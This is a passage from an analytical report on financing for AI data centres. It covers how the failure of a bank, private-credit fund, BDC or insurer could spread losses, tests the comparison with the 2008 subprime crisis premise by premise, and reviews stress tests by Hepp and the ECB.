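The Commission's six Democrats endorsed its conclusions and its four Republicans dissented, according to KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis report concludes* (2011). The majority said the crisis was avoidable and blamed weak regulation, reckless risk-taking, heavy borrowing and a lack of transparency.

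Three of the dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), argue in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that the majority focused too much on American regulation. Britain, Spain and Ireland also had housing bubbles, and banks failed in countries with stricter rules. The three put more weight on cheap credit from countries with large savings, such as China, and on investors everywhere accepting too little interest for the risks they took. Cheap credit also inflated commercial property prices and increased lending to risky companies, so subprime loans account for only part of the original losses. The subprime figures alone therefore somewhat overstate the gap between the original losses and the damage that followed.

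Spain's experience partly supports each side. Its rules kept its banks out of the conduit business, which shows that regulation could prevent that danger. But Spain still had a housing bubble and bank failures, so better rules on conduits would not have been enough to prevent a crisis.

Peter Wallison, the fourth dissenter, blamed government housing policy for pushing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to accept weaker mortgages. The majority replied that the two companies contributed to the crisis but followed private lenders into risky loans, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report*. US housing policy also does little to explain housing bubbles in countries without either company.

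Hennessey and colleagues also distinguish contagion, in which one firm's failure damages others, from a common shock, in which many firms fail because they made the same bad investment. The crisis had both. Lending froze in August 2007, more than a year before Lehman failed, because many banks owned similar mortgage securities. The run on money market funds in September 2008 was contagion from Lehman. An emergency loan to one firm can stop contagion, but firms that all lost money on the same investment need new capital, which the American government began to provide in October 2008.

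## How the failure of a data-centre lender could spread

When a lender fails, it stops advancing money it has promised. It may also sell its loans cheaply, and the banks and investors that funded it may lose money. How fast this happens depends largely on how quickly those banks and investors can demand their money back. Borrowers still owe what they have already drawn, so a developer that has drawn $500 million from a failed fund keeps paying interest to whoever takes over the fund's loans.

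### How different lenders fail

| Lender | Who can take money out | How fast | Who steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Depositors and short-term lenders | Hours or days | The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) |
| Private-credit fund with locked-in investors | Banks that lend to the fund | When the loan falls due, or sooner if the fund breaks its terms | Usually nobody, though the banks can take the fund's loans |
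| Listed lending company | Banks and bondholders, but not shareholders | When debt falls due, or sooner if the company breaks its terms | A bankruptcy court, or a rival that buys the company |
| Life insurer | Customers who cash in their policies | Days or weeks, until a regulator freezes withdrawals | State regulators and guaranty associations |

A bank can fail because losses use up its capital or because it cannot meet withdrawals. On 9 March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. Regulators closed it the next day. The FDIC insures up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, so most households have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, but companies often keep far more than that in one account. Banks now depend less on deposits that customers might suddenly withdraw. According to Fan Zhijing's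 summary of the Fed's November report, this risk is well below its 2022 peak. A sound bank that runs short of cash can borrow from the Fed against good collateral.

A private-credit fund whose investors have locked in their money can lose much of its value without a run. The investors get less back over the following years. The fund is more vulnerable if it has borrowed from banks, because the banks can demand repayment when the loans it has made go bad.

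Most listed lending companies in the United States are business development companies (BDCs), which raise money from the public and lend it mainly to mid-sized businesses. A shareholder who loses confidence in a BDC can only sell the shares to someone else, so the BDC does not have to pay out any cash. But American law generally requires its assets to be worth at least 1.5 times its debt. A BDC with $3 billion of loans and $1.6 billion of debt would reach that limit if its loans lost 20 percent of their value. It then could not borrow more and might have to suspend its dividend.

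Life insurers can suffer runs, even though they owe most of their money many years from now and often charge customers who cash in a policy early. In April 1991 California regulators seized Executive Life, which had invested heavily in junk bonds, after many customers cashed in their policies. Today, if an insurer cannot pay, a state guaranty association typically covers at least $250,000 of an annuity's value and collects the money from other insurers. This protects most customers but passes part of the loss to healthy insurers.

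### Who is exposed to whom

The largest American banks have "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to AI infrastructure, according to the Fed report that Lichtenberg describes. The total covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private-credit vehicles and utilities. *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026) names JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and Bank of America among the biggest backers of data centres.

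| Who is exposed | To what | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Largest US banks | Companies, vehicles and funds involved in AI infrastructure | Close to $1 trillion |
| Large US banks | Private-equity firms, BDCs and private-credit funds, for any purpose | About $650 billion |
| Private-credit funds | AI-related companies | More than $200 billion |
| Life insurers | Private credit of every kind | Perhaps 10 percent of their portfolios |

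There appears to be no public breakdown of how much of the $1 trillion is undrawn or senior. The total probably includes undrawn credit lines, because the Fed usually measures such exposure by what banks have committed to lend. A bank cannot lose money on an unused line, but companies tend to draw on their lines when they are worried, so an undrawn line can become a loan just as the borrower gets weaker. In March 2020 American companies drew hundreds of billions of dollars within weeks.

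The total also combines very different risks. A $1 billion loan to Microsoft counts the same as a $1 billion loan to a developer with a half-built site and one unrated tenant. A loan to a private-credit fund may count in full even if only 5% of the fund's lending goes to AI companies. The total therefore measures how many connections banks have with the industry, but it is a poor guide to how much they could lose.

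American banks and credit unions had $29.2 trillion of assets at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*. The $1 trillion is about 3.4 percent of that, but it is a larger share of the assets of the few banks that hold it. Banks had committed $2.6 trillion to other financial firms, according to the same publication. About a quarter of that, the $650 billion in the table, was committed to private-equity firms, BDCs and private-credit funds. Adding the $650 billion to the $1 trillion would count some loans twice.

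Estimates of bank lending to private credit vary widely. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, puts drawn and undrawn credit lines at about $220 billion in its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026). It defines private credit narrowly, as direct loans to medium-sized companies, and adds that commercial data suggest a figure more than twice as large. The Asian Banker's *FSB flags supervisory data gaps across 2t private credit market* gives a range of $270 billion to $500 billion for those commercial estimates. Even $500 billion is small relative to the banks' total assets, but in a crisis regulators would struggle to identify which banks had lent to a failing fund.

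Insurers' direct losses would probably be manageable on average. The estimate that life insurers hold around 10 percent of their portfolios in private credit comes from the Financial Stability Board, as reported in Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks’ Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026). Suppose an insurer has $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital, and that 5 percent of its private credit goes to AI companies, as at the typical fund:

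AI loans = $100 billion × 10% × 5% = $500 million

If the insurer lost half of that money, it would lose about 3 percent of its capital. The calculation leaves out data-centre bonds and notes like Hyperion's, and some insurers are much more exposed than average. Private-equity firms own insurers that buy debt those firms arrange, as Apollo's insurer Athene did when it bought into the chip vehicle for Anthropic. The largest life insurers also have more debt relative to their capital than for most of their history.

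European banks have less direct exposure. The ECB said in November that a fall in AI-related assets would not materially hurt euro-area banks directly, but could hurt them through their strong links with funds and other non-banks.

### Direct losses and cut credit lines

In the earlier example, a $100 data centre sold for $60, so the owners lost their $25 and the lenders lost $15 of their $75. Suppose the only lender was a private-credit fund that had borrowed $30 of the $75 from a bank and raised the other $45 from investors such as pension funds. The fund's investors would lose the whole $15, and the bank would get all its money back. The bank would lose money only if the data centre sold for less than $30, and even then the fund's other loans might cover the difference.

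The bank is protected at the expense of the investors, who lose a third of their money. They would have lost only a fifth if the fund had not borrowed. The Financial Stability Board warns that borrowing at several levels (by the company, the fund and the fund's investors) can magnify losses in this way.

When banks lend directly to developers, as about 20 did for Oracle's site in New Mexico, there are no fund investors to absorb losses first. The banks' main defence is their own capital, which the Fed says is near historic highs. A 5 percent loss on the whole $1 trillion would cost banks $50 billion, less than the American banking industry has recently earned in a single quarter. However, banks had about $300 billion of unrealised losses on their securities at the end of 2025, and their capital would shrink if they had to sell those securities.

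Banks can spread the trouble even if they lose no money themselves. A bank worried about data centres may lend less against a fund's loans or decline to renew the fund's credit line. It may also cut its lending to the companies the fund finances. Roughly half of the companies that borrow from private-credit funds also have bank credit lines, according to Wealth Professional's *Private credit's retail boom is making regulators nervous* (2026). Such a company could lose both sources of money at once, even if it has done nothing wrong.

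This has already happened to a limited extent outside AI. Some banks began to examine their loans to private markets more closely after the car-parts maker First Brands, the car lender Tricolor and the British mortgage lender Market Financial Solutions defaulted. The Bank of England said in July that this closer scrutiny might be prudent but could make it harder for companies to borrow.

Banks as a group have also passed on less risk than they appear to have. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps a pool of loans but pays an investor to cover the first losses. The Asian Banker reports that private-credit funds are the largest investors in these deals in Europe, and some borrow from banks to invest. Suppose a fund agrees to cover the first $80 million of losses on one bank's loans and borrows $40 million from a second bank to finance the deal. The first bank is well protected, especially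 if the fund put up the $80 million in cash at the start. But if losses on the loans are large, the second bank may not get its $40 million back, so the two banks together have shed only $40 million of the risk.

Two things limit how far banks cut credit. Many of their credit lines are contractual commitments that they cannot cancel at will. A bank with a senior claim also has good reason to give a fund more time, because a hurried sale reduces the value of its collateral. It is less likely to wait if other banks have also lent to the fund and each fears the others will get their money out first.

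### A solvent fund that has to sell

A bank usually caps its lending to a private-credit fund at a share of the fund's eligible loans. A loan can become ineligible if the borrower misses a payment or construction falls far behind schedule.

Suppose a fund holds $10 billion of data-centre loans and owes banks $4 billion, its limit of 40 percent of eligible loans. A large tenant then gets into trouble, and $3 billion of the loans become ineligible. The limit falls to 40 percent of $7 billion, or $2.8 billion, so the fund is $1.2 billion over the limit.

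Few buyers want the troubled loans, so the fund sells good ones at 85 cents on the dollar. If it sells loans with a face value of *x* billion dollars and uses the money to repay its banks, it meets the limit when:

4 − 0.85*x* = 0.4 × (7 − *x*)

0.45*x* = 1.2

*x* ≈ 2.7

The fund is $1.2 billion over its borrowing limit and has to sell $2.7 billion of loans to comply. Each dollar of loans it sells brings in 85 cents to repay debt but also lowers the limit by 40 cents, so the excess shrinks by only 45 cents.

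The fund loses $0.4 billion on the sale but remains solvent. It still has $4.3 billion of good loans and owes $1.7 billion, so it could repay its banks even if the troubled $3 billion proved worthless.

The outcome depends heavily on the price:

| Price per dollar of loans | Loans the fund must sell | Loss on the sale |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $2.0 billion | nothing |
| $0.85 | $2.7 billion | $0.4 billion |
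| $0.70 | $4.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $0.60 | $6.0 billion | $2.4 billion |

If the price falls from 85 to 60 cents, the fund must sell more than twice as much, and the extra sales are likely to push the price down further. Below about 57 cents, the fund could not meet the limit even by selling all its good loans.

These sales can force a second fund to sell loans too, even if it has made no bad ones. Suppose the second fund also has $10 billion of data-centre loans, all eligible, and owes its banks $3.5 billion, which is below its limit of $4 billion. If similar loans sell for 85 cents on the dollar and its banks value its loans at that price, the limit falls to $3.4 billion and the fund has to sell about $0.2 billion of loans. If the price falls to 75 cents, it has to sell about $1.1 billion, even though all its borrowers are still paying on time. A third fund with the same loans that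 owed only $2 billion would not have to sell any unless the price fell below 50 cents.

Problems therefore spread from one fund to another through the funds' borrowing, but many funds borrow little. The Bank of England collected data from 17 managers of private-credit and private-equity funds that invest in British companies. Around half of the funds appeared to have little or no borrowing secured on their assets. However, the exercise excluded infrastructure lending, so funds that specialise in data centres may well borrow more.

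The first fund might be able to avoid selling. Investors in private-credit funds often promise more money than the fund has yet asked for. If this fund could call in $1.2 billion, it could repay the banks. The pension funds and insurers that made the promises might then have to sell shares or bonds to raise the cash. Alternatively, the banks could waive the limit for a few months.

Buyers could also stop the fall in prices. A three-year loan that pays 9 percent interest and costs 85 cents on the dollar returns more than 15 percent a year if the borrower repays in full. That should attract funds that have spare cash and can wait several years, unless they also doubt that the tenant will pay.

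Private loans rarely trade, which slows the spread of losses between funds. Accounting rules also let a fund disregard a forced sale when it values its own loans. But managers have a lot of discretion over these valuations and may update them only once a quarter. The Financial Stability Board warns that this can add to uncertainty when markets are under stress. If investors think a fund is overvaluing its loans, they have a reason to withdraw their money before the valuation falls.

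### Withdrawals and doubt about other lenders

Most investors in private credit cannot withdraw. In the Bank of England's data, just under a quarter of the value of private credit to British companies came from funds and other vehicles that let investors withdraw periodically. In the United States the main concern is BDCs that are not listed on a stock exchange. They sell shares to wealthy individuals and usually offer to buy back up to 5 percent of the fund each quarter.

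If everyone wanted to leave and the fund bought back 5 percent of what remained each quarter, the share of the money still in the fund after a year would be:

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

Paying out half of the money would take about three and a half years, which gives the fund time to use repayments from its borrowers instead of selling loans in a hurry.

But the limit also encourages investors to ask for their money early. If investors who own 20 percent of a fund ask to leave, each gets only a quarter of the amount requested. Someone who wants $10,000 may therefore ask for $40,000, and someone who had planned to stay may ask to leave too, in case more investors do so later. The Bank of England says the limits have largely worked as intended but can prompt pre-emptive requests.

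In May 2026 the Fed reported a notable increase in withdrawal requests at some unlisted BDCs, some of which restricted payments, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The Fed judged that further withdrawals posed a limited risk to financial stability. Fan reports that BDCs were still restricting withdrawals in November and that more money was leaving than arriving. The limits on withdrawals have thus prevented a rapid run but have not restored investors' confidence.

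These withdrawals began for reasons other than data centres, including the worry that AI will damage the software companies that many private lenders have lent to heavily. A fund that lends to both industries has some protection, because weak demand for AI would hurt its data-centre loans but help some of its software borrowers. It could still lose on both if interest rates rose or a recession began.

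Doubt about which lenders are sound can spread faster than losses. Suppose that ten lenders finance data centres and one of them has large hidden losses, but nobody knows which. A money manager could lend to any of them for a month at 6 percent a year and earn about 0.5 percent. If the manager has lent to the weak one and it fails, the manager will lose 20 percent. With a one-in-ten chance of having chosen that lender, the expected loss is 2 percent, four times what the manager could earn. Sensible managers will therefore lend to none of the ten, and the nine sound lenders will lose their funding too.

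Michael Barr of the Fed similarly warned in November that opaque financing can make sell-offs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". The Bank of England said the same month that complex and circular AI financing was making stress more likely to spread from one area to another. It reported that such spillovers had been limited so far, despite repeated swings in investors' views of AI companies' earnings.

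Better information is the easiest remedy. The Fed tests each year whether large banks could withstand a severe recession, and EconoTimes reports that these tests cover banks' AI exposures. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, said in November that staff had also begun modelling outcomes for AI ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment. No comparable public test covers American private-credit funds.

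Central banks could lend if a sound part of the market lost its funding. In an emergency, the Fed can lend to firms that are not banks, but it needs the Treasury's approval and must open the programme to many firms, so it could support a whole market but not rescue a single insolvent fund. The Bank of England has a facility that lends to insurers and pension funds, but only against British government bonds. It would help a pension fund that suddenly had to send cash to a private-credit manager, but it would not lend against data-centre loans.

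### Stalled projects and unpaid contractors

A lender's failure does the most direct harm to a developer that is still building. Suppose a fund has promised a $1 billion construction loan and fails after advancing $600 million. The developer needs another $400 million to finish a building that does not yet earn rent. A new lender will probably want to be repaid before the failed fund, whose creditors may object. The developer could spend months negotiating while interest builds up and the tenant waits.

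Contractors feel the effects sooner. If they do $50 million of work a month and normally wait two months for payment, the developer owes them $100 million when the loan money stops. The contractors owe wages to their workers and money to suppliers of steel, cable and cooling equipment. American states generally let unpaid contractors claim a share of the property's value, in some cases ahead of the lender. Such a claim may eventually get them paid, but a small electrical firm could run out of cash before then.

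Delays also affect companies that never borrowed from the fund. A utility may have built power lines for a campus that now uses no electricity, and unless the developer paid a large deposit, the utility's shareholders or other customers will have to cover the cost. Chips ordered for the site may have nowhere to be installed. If the lease lets the tenant leave when a building is very late, the developer could also lose the rent that was supposed to repay everyone.

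Guarantees from chip makers may not help if a lender fails during construction. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for a campus that SB Energy is developing in Ohio. Nvidia pays if certain tenants become insolvent or miss payments, but the guarantee takes effect only as each lease begins. It would protect lenders to a finished building whose tenant has failed, but not a developer that loses its lender while still building.

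A project whose lender fails is more likely to be finished if it has a strong tenant. If Meta or Microsoft needed the building, it could pay for the remaining work itself, which would probably be cheaper than starting elsewhere. Large construction loans also usually come from a group of lenders, so if one fails, only part of the money is missing. Projects with a single private lender and an unprofitable tenant are much more likely to stall.

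### Effects on growth and jobs

The economy would lose some of the spending that AI has added. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom. In an economy of just over $30 trillion, those gains are worth a little over $90 billion and $180 billion a year.

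S&P attributes a much larger share of the growth in private spending to AI investment. Both estimates can be right, because Furman compares the effect with the whole economy after subtracting imports, which account for most of the AI investment. S&P compares AI investment only with the increase in private spending, a far smaller number, and does not subtract imports.

Suppose that private spending in a $30 trillion economy rises by $500 billion in a year, that AI investment accounts for $200 billion of the increase, and that $140 billion of this pays for imported equipment:

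share of growth in private spending = 200 ÷ 500 = 40%

addition to GDP = (200 − 140) ÷ 30,000 = 0.2%

Furman's measure is the better guide to what the United States would lose if construction stopped, because cancelling an order for chips made in Taiwan mainly reduces output in Taiwan. S&P's comparison is still useful because it suggests that other private spending has been growing slowly, so little else would make up for a fall in AI investment.

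Economists often assume that unemployment rises by about half a percentage point when output falls 1 percent below its normal path. By that rule, which is only approximate, losing the whole 0.6 percent would raise American unemployment by 0.3 points, or about 500,000 people. Many of the first to lose work would be in construction. The jobs would disappear gradually if companies finished the sites they had already started.

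A stock-market crash could do more harm than the end of construction. Suppose American households lose $10 trillion of share wealth and cut their annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, which is in line with common estimates. They would spend $300 billion less a year, about 1 percent of GDP. Wealthy households own most shares and can draw on savings, so the full cut might take a year or two to appear. People who own no shares could lose work as a result.

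Companies with no connection to AI could also find it harder to borrow. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* explains that lenders may supply less credit when their assets lose value. A bank might need $10 of capital for every $100 of loans and have none to spare. If it lost $1 billion, it would have to raise new capital or cut its lending by $10 billion. A bank with $2 billion of spare capital could absorb the same loss and keep lending, so high bank capital protects shops and factories as well as depositors.

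The Bank of England has estimated how such effects might combine in Britain. In its scenario, American share prices fall by 45 percent over six quarters, companies' borrowing spreads rise by 3.5 percentage points and the dollar weakens. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive corporate credit accounts for about half of that fall and lower share prices for just over a third. British banks had already withstood tougher conditions in the Bank's stress tests, so the banking system should survive such a recession.

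That result is reassuring about banks, but it depends partly on government bond markets working well, as they did in the scenario. The Bank says the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure. Governments and central banks may also have less room to help than usual. The Fed could cut interest rates if share prices collapsed, but it would be less willing to do so while energy prices were keeping inflation high. Governments could spend more or cut taxes, but many already have large and growing debts.

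## Whether the comparison with 2008 holds

Critics who compare AI debt with the mortgage securities of 2008 usually point to hidden borrowing and to pension money at risk. TechRadar's *'Subprime data center crisis' could threaten the global economy*, which draws on the writer Ed Zitron, adds that both booms rested on a belief that demand would grow forever. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

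1. AI debt is large enough to matter.
2. Its losses would come together.
3. Ratings and disclosures understate the risk.
4. The holders have borrowed heavily themselves, from lenders who can quickly withdraw.
5. Nobody can see who would lose.
6. The economy depends on the spending.

Some of TechRadar's figures support the argument poorly, though it doesn't depend on them. The article says planned data-centre capacity is about 15 times annual demand for computing, but this compares today's demand with buildings that may not open for years, if at all. It also puts banks' exposure to private credit at more than $1.4 trillion, nearly three times the top of the Financial Stability Board's range of estimates.

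### How widely people share the worry

In September and October 2026 the Fed asked 23 contacts at banks, broker-dealers, investment funds and advisory firms about risks to the financial system. According to Lichtenberg, 87 percent of them cited AI, up from 50 percent in the spring and 30 percent in autumn 2025 (WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025)). The samples are tiny, with 20 of 23 contacts citing AI in the latest survey and 10 of 20 in the spring, but a jump that large is unlikely to be chance alone.

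In a Federal Reserve survey, 87 percent of respondents named AI as a prominent risk to financial stability. They had several dangers in mind, including cyberattacks, complex financing and a slowdown in AI companies' profits, according to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, a Hong Kong report on the survey. The share who fear a debt crisis is therefore probably well below 87 percent. Fan reports that respondents expected the worst damage from cyberattacks and government debt. A more relevant Bank of America survey, which Patterson and Mallaby cited in August, found that almost 40 percent of fund managers thought hyperscalers' capital spending was the most likely source of a panic in the debt market.

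Officials disagree about the risk. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in November that disappointing returns on AI could cause a large fall in share prices (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had dismissed the idea of systemic risk (Ruberry, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, 2026), but his confidence is weak evidence because his administration wants the data centres built. Widespread worry is slightly reassuring because nervous lenders ask for better terms, whereas most buyers of AAA mortgage securities in 2006 saw no need to ask.

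### Is the debt large enough?

Subprime mortgages came to $1.5 trillion in 2006, or 10.9 percent of American GDP, according to *Stress in global private credit markets and its implications for euro area financial stability* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, ECB, 2026). Bernanke probably used a narrower definition to get his figure of well under $1 trillion.

AI debt is smaller relative to the economy. Adding about $200 billion of private loans to the Fed's figure of $1.1 trillion for public AI debt gives $1.3 trillion, a little over 4 percent of GDP, though banks' construction loans would raise the total. Much of this debt is also far safer than a subprime mortgage. Without the hyperscalers' own bonds, Hepp's August total falls to about $545 billion, or less than 2 percent of GDP.

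Critics can fairly reply that the debt is growing fast and that seven technology companies also have $3 trillion of leases, guarantees and purchase contracts, equal to a further 10 percent of GDP. Cera and colleagues cite market estimates that data centres may need $3 trillion over the next few years and that private credit could provide up to 30 percent of it. That would be up to $900 billion, more than four times what private-credit funds now lend to AI companies.

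AI debt is therefore large enough to hurt its holders badly. But subprime losses were small compared with the damage that followed, so the size of the debt is a poor guide to how much damage it could cause. Who holds the debt and how they paid for it matter more.

### Would the losses come together?

The critics' best premise is that an investor's different holdings can all depend on demand for AI computing. Hepp's Chicago Booth article describes an institution in this position, which owns hyperscaler shares, a data-centre fund, a private-credit fund that lends to specialist compute providers, and securities from an insurer that invests in infrastructure. Sløk makes the same point about ordinary savers. The ten largest companies make up 40 percent of the S&P 500 share index, AI has driven most of the index's recent returns, and many of the same companies now sell large amounts of bonds.

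The financing could also make a fall worse. Hepp's working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), argues that long-term contracts act as a kind of credit. A developer with a signed contract is worth more, so it can borrow more and build more. If lenders start to doubt that the customer will pay, the developer's value falls, it can borrow less, and it may be unable to refinance its existing debt. House prices and mortgage lending reinforced each other in much the same way before 2007.

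Two events in July 2026 showed how such doubts might start. A Chinese laboratory released a free model that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones, and American lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models. Either could reduce demand for paid computing.

AI companies can also fail separately, and a successful rival may take over the failed company's data centres. In the 2008 crisis, by contrast, house prices fell across the whole country, and a family that lost its home did not create a new buyer for it. This difference protects lenders when one lab loses business to another, but not in a general slump.

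### Do ratings and disclosures understate the risk?

Some of the risk is probably hidden, but less than in 2007. S&P thinks that technology companies have more AI-linked liabilities than anyone has counted. The Fed notes that guarantees let strong companies support weak projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the companies that give them. Private ratings also appear to be too generous.

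The worst rating errors before 2008 came from repackaging BBB tranches into new AAA securities. Data-centre securities have tranches too, but there is no comparable market in securities made from other deals' junior tranches. A rating that is two or three notches too high can hurt an insurer, but it is much less dangerous than a AAA rating on a security that turns out to be junk.

Investors in public markets have also stopped relying on the ratings. Swap prices for Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave imply far more risk than the agencies' ratings do, so a downgrade would surprise few people. The critics' case is stronger for private loans, which have no market price that could show a rating is wrong.

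### Are the holders leveraged and funded short-term?

The comparison with 2008 is weakest on leverage. Sløk told Patterson and Mallaby that investment banks had leverage of more than 30 in 2008, while banks now have about 10 and private-credit lenders between one and two. Sløk's employer, Apollo, sells private credit and owns a life insurer, so he has an interest in private credit appearing safe, but his figure for private-credit lenders is consistent with the legal limit on borrowing by business development companies (BDCs).

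His figures appear to mix two measures. A bank's leverage usually means assets divided by equity, while the BDC limit of two means debt divided by equity. A BDC at the limit has $3 of assets for every dollar of equity. Measured in the same way:

| Lender | Assets per dollar of equity | Fall in assets that wipes out the equity |
|---|---|---|
| Investment bank, 2008 | $30 | 3% |
| Typical bank today | $10 | 10% |
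| BDC at the legal limit | $3 | 33% |
| BDC with equal debt and equity | $2 | 50% |

The funding is also safer than it was in 2008, because most private-credit funds and life insurers have money they can keep for years, whereas conduits and investment banks had to keep renewing very short loans.

The best argument for the comparison involves hedge funds that own little data-centre debt. Hedge funds' leverage is at its highest since the Fed's records began in 2013. Some funds buy Treasury bonds, mostly with borrowed money, and sell futures on the same bonds to profit from small price differences. Sløk says that investors in this trade, known as the basis trade, hold almost 10 percent of all Treasuries. If AI shares collapsed and lenders demanded more collateral, these funds might have to sell Treasuries quickly. Their mix of leverage and short-term funding would then be dangerous, but it would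 not come from the AI debt itself.

### Can anyone see who would lose?

In *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, Gomes (2026) argued in August that complexity and financial innovation are now the Fed's main challenge. The Fed's November report partly answers the complaint in that title. It shows that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, BDCs and other private lenders hold the riskier slices of data-centre developers' debt, but there is no public list of which funds and insurers hold the most.

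Estimates of how much private credit European institutions hold are rough. The EU's insurance regulator puts it at 5.1 percent of insurers' assets and 4.4 percent of pension funds'. Cera and colleagues use a narrower definition, which mainly excludes mortgages, and get 2.3 and 1.4 percent. They also find that a few large institutions hold much of the total, so an individual insurer can be in danger even if the average looks safe.

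Mallaby complains that regulators have delivered none of the transparency they promised after 2008. The complaint is fair for private funds but too harsh for large banks, which the Fed now tests every year. A lack of information does the most harm when lenders can withdraw their money overnight. In 2008, banks that doubted one another stopped lending within days. Investors who doubt a private-credit fund usually have to wait years to get their money back, so their doubts cause less panic.

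### Does the economy depend on the spending?

AI investment has been an important source of growth. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that chip factories and data centres added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to US GDP growth in the three years to 2025, though they note that this is an overestimate because some of the equipment was imported. Sløk expects data-centre construction to rise from about 1 percent of GDP to 3 percent at its peak. He worries most about the speed of the increase, because spending could also fall quickly.

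Earlier booms were often larger. Aldasoro and colleagues find that Japan's commercial-property boom of the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were more than five times as large relative to GDP as the AI boom was in mid-2025. On average, growth slowed by more than a percentage point after such booms ended. The American housing bust was also a bigger shock to construction, as home building fell from more than 6 percent of GDP in 2005 to about 2.5 percent in 2010.

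Families owed the mortgages behind the 2008 crisis, and millions of them cut their spending as they lost their homes or owed more than their homes were worth. AI debt cannot do this kind of damage, because companies owe it. According to Fan, American households' debt is below its historical median relative to GDP. Households are exposed to AI mainly through the shares they own. A collapse in AI could cause a recession, but it would probably begin with falling share prices and investment rather than with families unable to pay their debts.

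### Hepp's stress test

Hepp assumes a severe fall in what investors will pay for AI companies, which takes $10–14 trillion off the value of AI-linked shares. He calls this an illustration and gives it no probability. He then traces the effect on each kind of debt. Loans secured on shares are affected first, because the borrower must quickly add collateral. Asset-backed loans shrink as lenders revalue the collateral. Project loans are affected only if the tenant weakens, the borrower breaks a loan condition or the debt needs refinancing. For the strongest companies, the main effect is wider spreads.

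Hepp puts realised credit losses at $60–140 billion, about $1 for every $100 of lost share value. Most of the first losses fall on the funds and insurers that hold the junior claims, rather than on regulated banks.

The result depends mostly on his assumption that hyperscalers keep paying. If their bonds lose nothing, the losses fall on the other $545 billion of debt:

$60 billion ÷ $545 billion ≈ 11%

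$140 billion ÷ $545 billion ≈ 26%

Those are heavy losses for the riskier lenders, so the test is fairly harsh. But the amount of debt is uncertain. If private credit were $400 billion instead of Hepp's estimate of $200 billion, and lenders lost a quarter of the extra money, total losses would rise by $50 billion. Hepp also leaves out leases that have not begun and guarantees made by chip makers.

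Realised losses also exclude falls in the price of bonds that never default. If spreads on the $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds widened by one percentage point, and that cut the bonds' price by about 8 percent, holders would lose about $42 billion on paper. An insurer could usually wait for the price to recover, but a fund facing withdrawals might have to sell.

Hepp's conclusion that banks are mostly protected is more reliable than his total, because it depends on the order of repayment. The conclusion would still be wrong if banks had lent heavily to the funds that take the first losses, or if a few banks held most of the construction loans.

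### The ECB's stress test

Cera and colleagues test European banks, insurers and pension funds against trouble in private credit around the world. They add the losses in three stages:

| Stage | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Private credit | 10% of ordinary loans default and lenders lose half of each; 30% of software companies' loans default and lenders lose 80% |
| Other software debt | The same 30% and 80% for software companies' junk bonds and leveraged loans (bank-arranged loans to companies with a lot of debt) |
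| Market reaction | Shares fall 30% and junk bonds lose 25% of their value |

Banks lose no more than 1.3 percent of their equity, even after all three stages. They have lent relatively little to private-credit funds and are first in line for repayment. Insurers lose the most money, but pension funds lose the most relative to their size, 5 to 6 percent of total assets, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ECB*.

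Almost all of the pension funds' loss comes from the market reaction. The assumed loss on software loans is 30% × 80% = 24 percent, and private credit is 1.4 percent of pension funds' assets. Even if every one of those loans had gone to a software company, the loss would be:

1.4% × 24% ≈ 0.3% of assets

By contrast, a fund with only a sixth of its money in shares loses 5 percent of its assets if shares fall 30 percent. The economists chose that fall as an extreme case, so their test shows how much pension funds would lose in a share crash, but it cannot show whether bad private loans would cause one.

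The test is also an imperfect test of AI debt. Software companies are most likely to default if AI succeeds and takes their customers, but in that case loans to data centres would probably do well. The 30 percent fall in share prices better fits a scenario in which AI disappoints. The test also assumes that investment-grade bond prices stay the same, although hyperscaler bonds are the largest category of AI debt.

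Cera and colleagues think insurers and pension funds can bear such losses because they do not face sudden withdrawals. This is usually right, but funds that borrow can still need cash quickly. Many British pension funds had used borrowed money to buy more government bonds. When bond prices fell in September 2022, the funds had to find cash within days, and their sales pushed prices down further until the Bank of England began buying bonds.

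### The share fall of November 2026

Lee Seok-woo (2026) reports in *AI발 금융위험 경고한 미연준, 17일 엔비디아 첫 시험대* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and that technology shares fell sharply. In the following week, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, according to Morningstar. That is between 29 and 40 percent of the loss in Hepp's test, though he counts only AI-linked shares.

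Prices had partly recovered by 26 November, when the Bank of England reported that spillovers to other markets had been limited. Some hedge funds had made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing. Oracle's debt became more expensive to insure, but the average investment-grade spread was still low late in the month, so investors evidently distinguished between weak AI borrowers and other borrowers.

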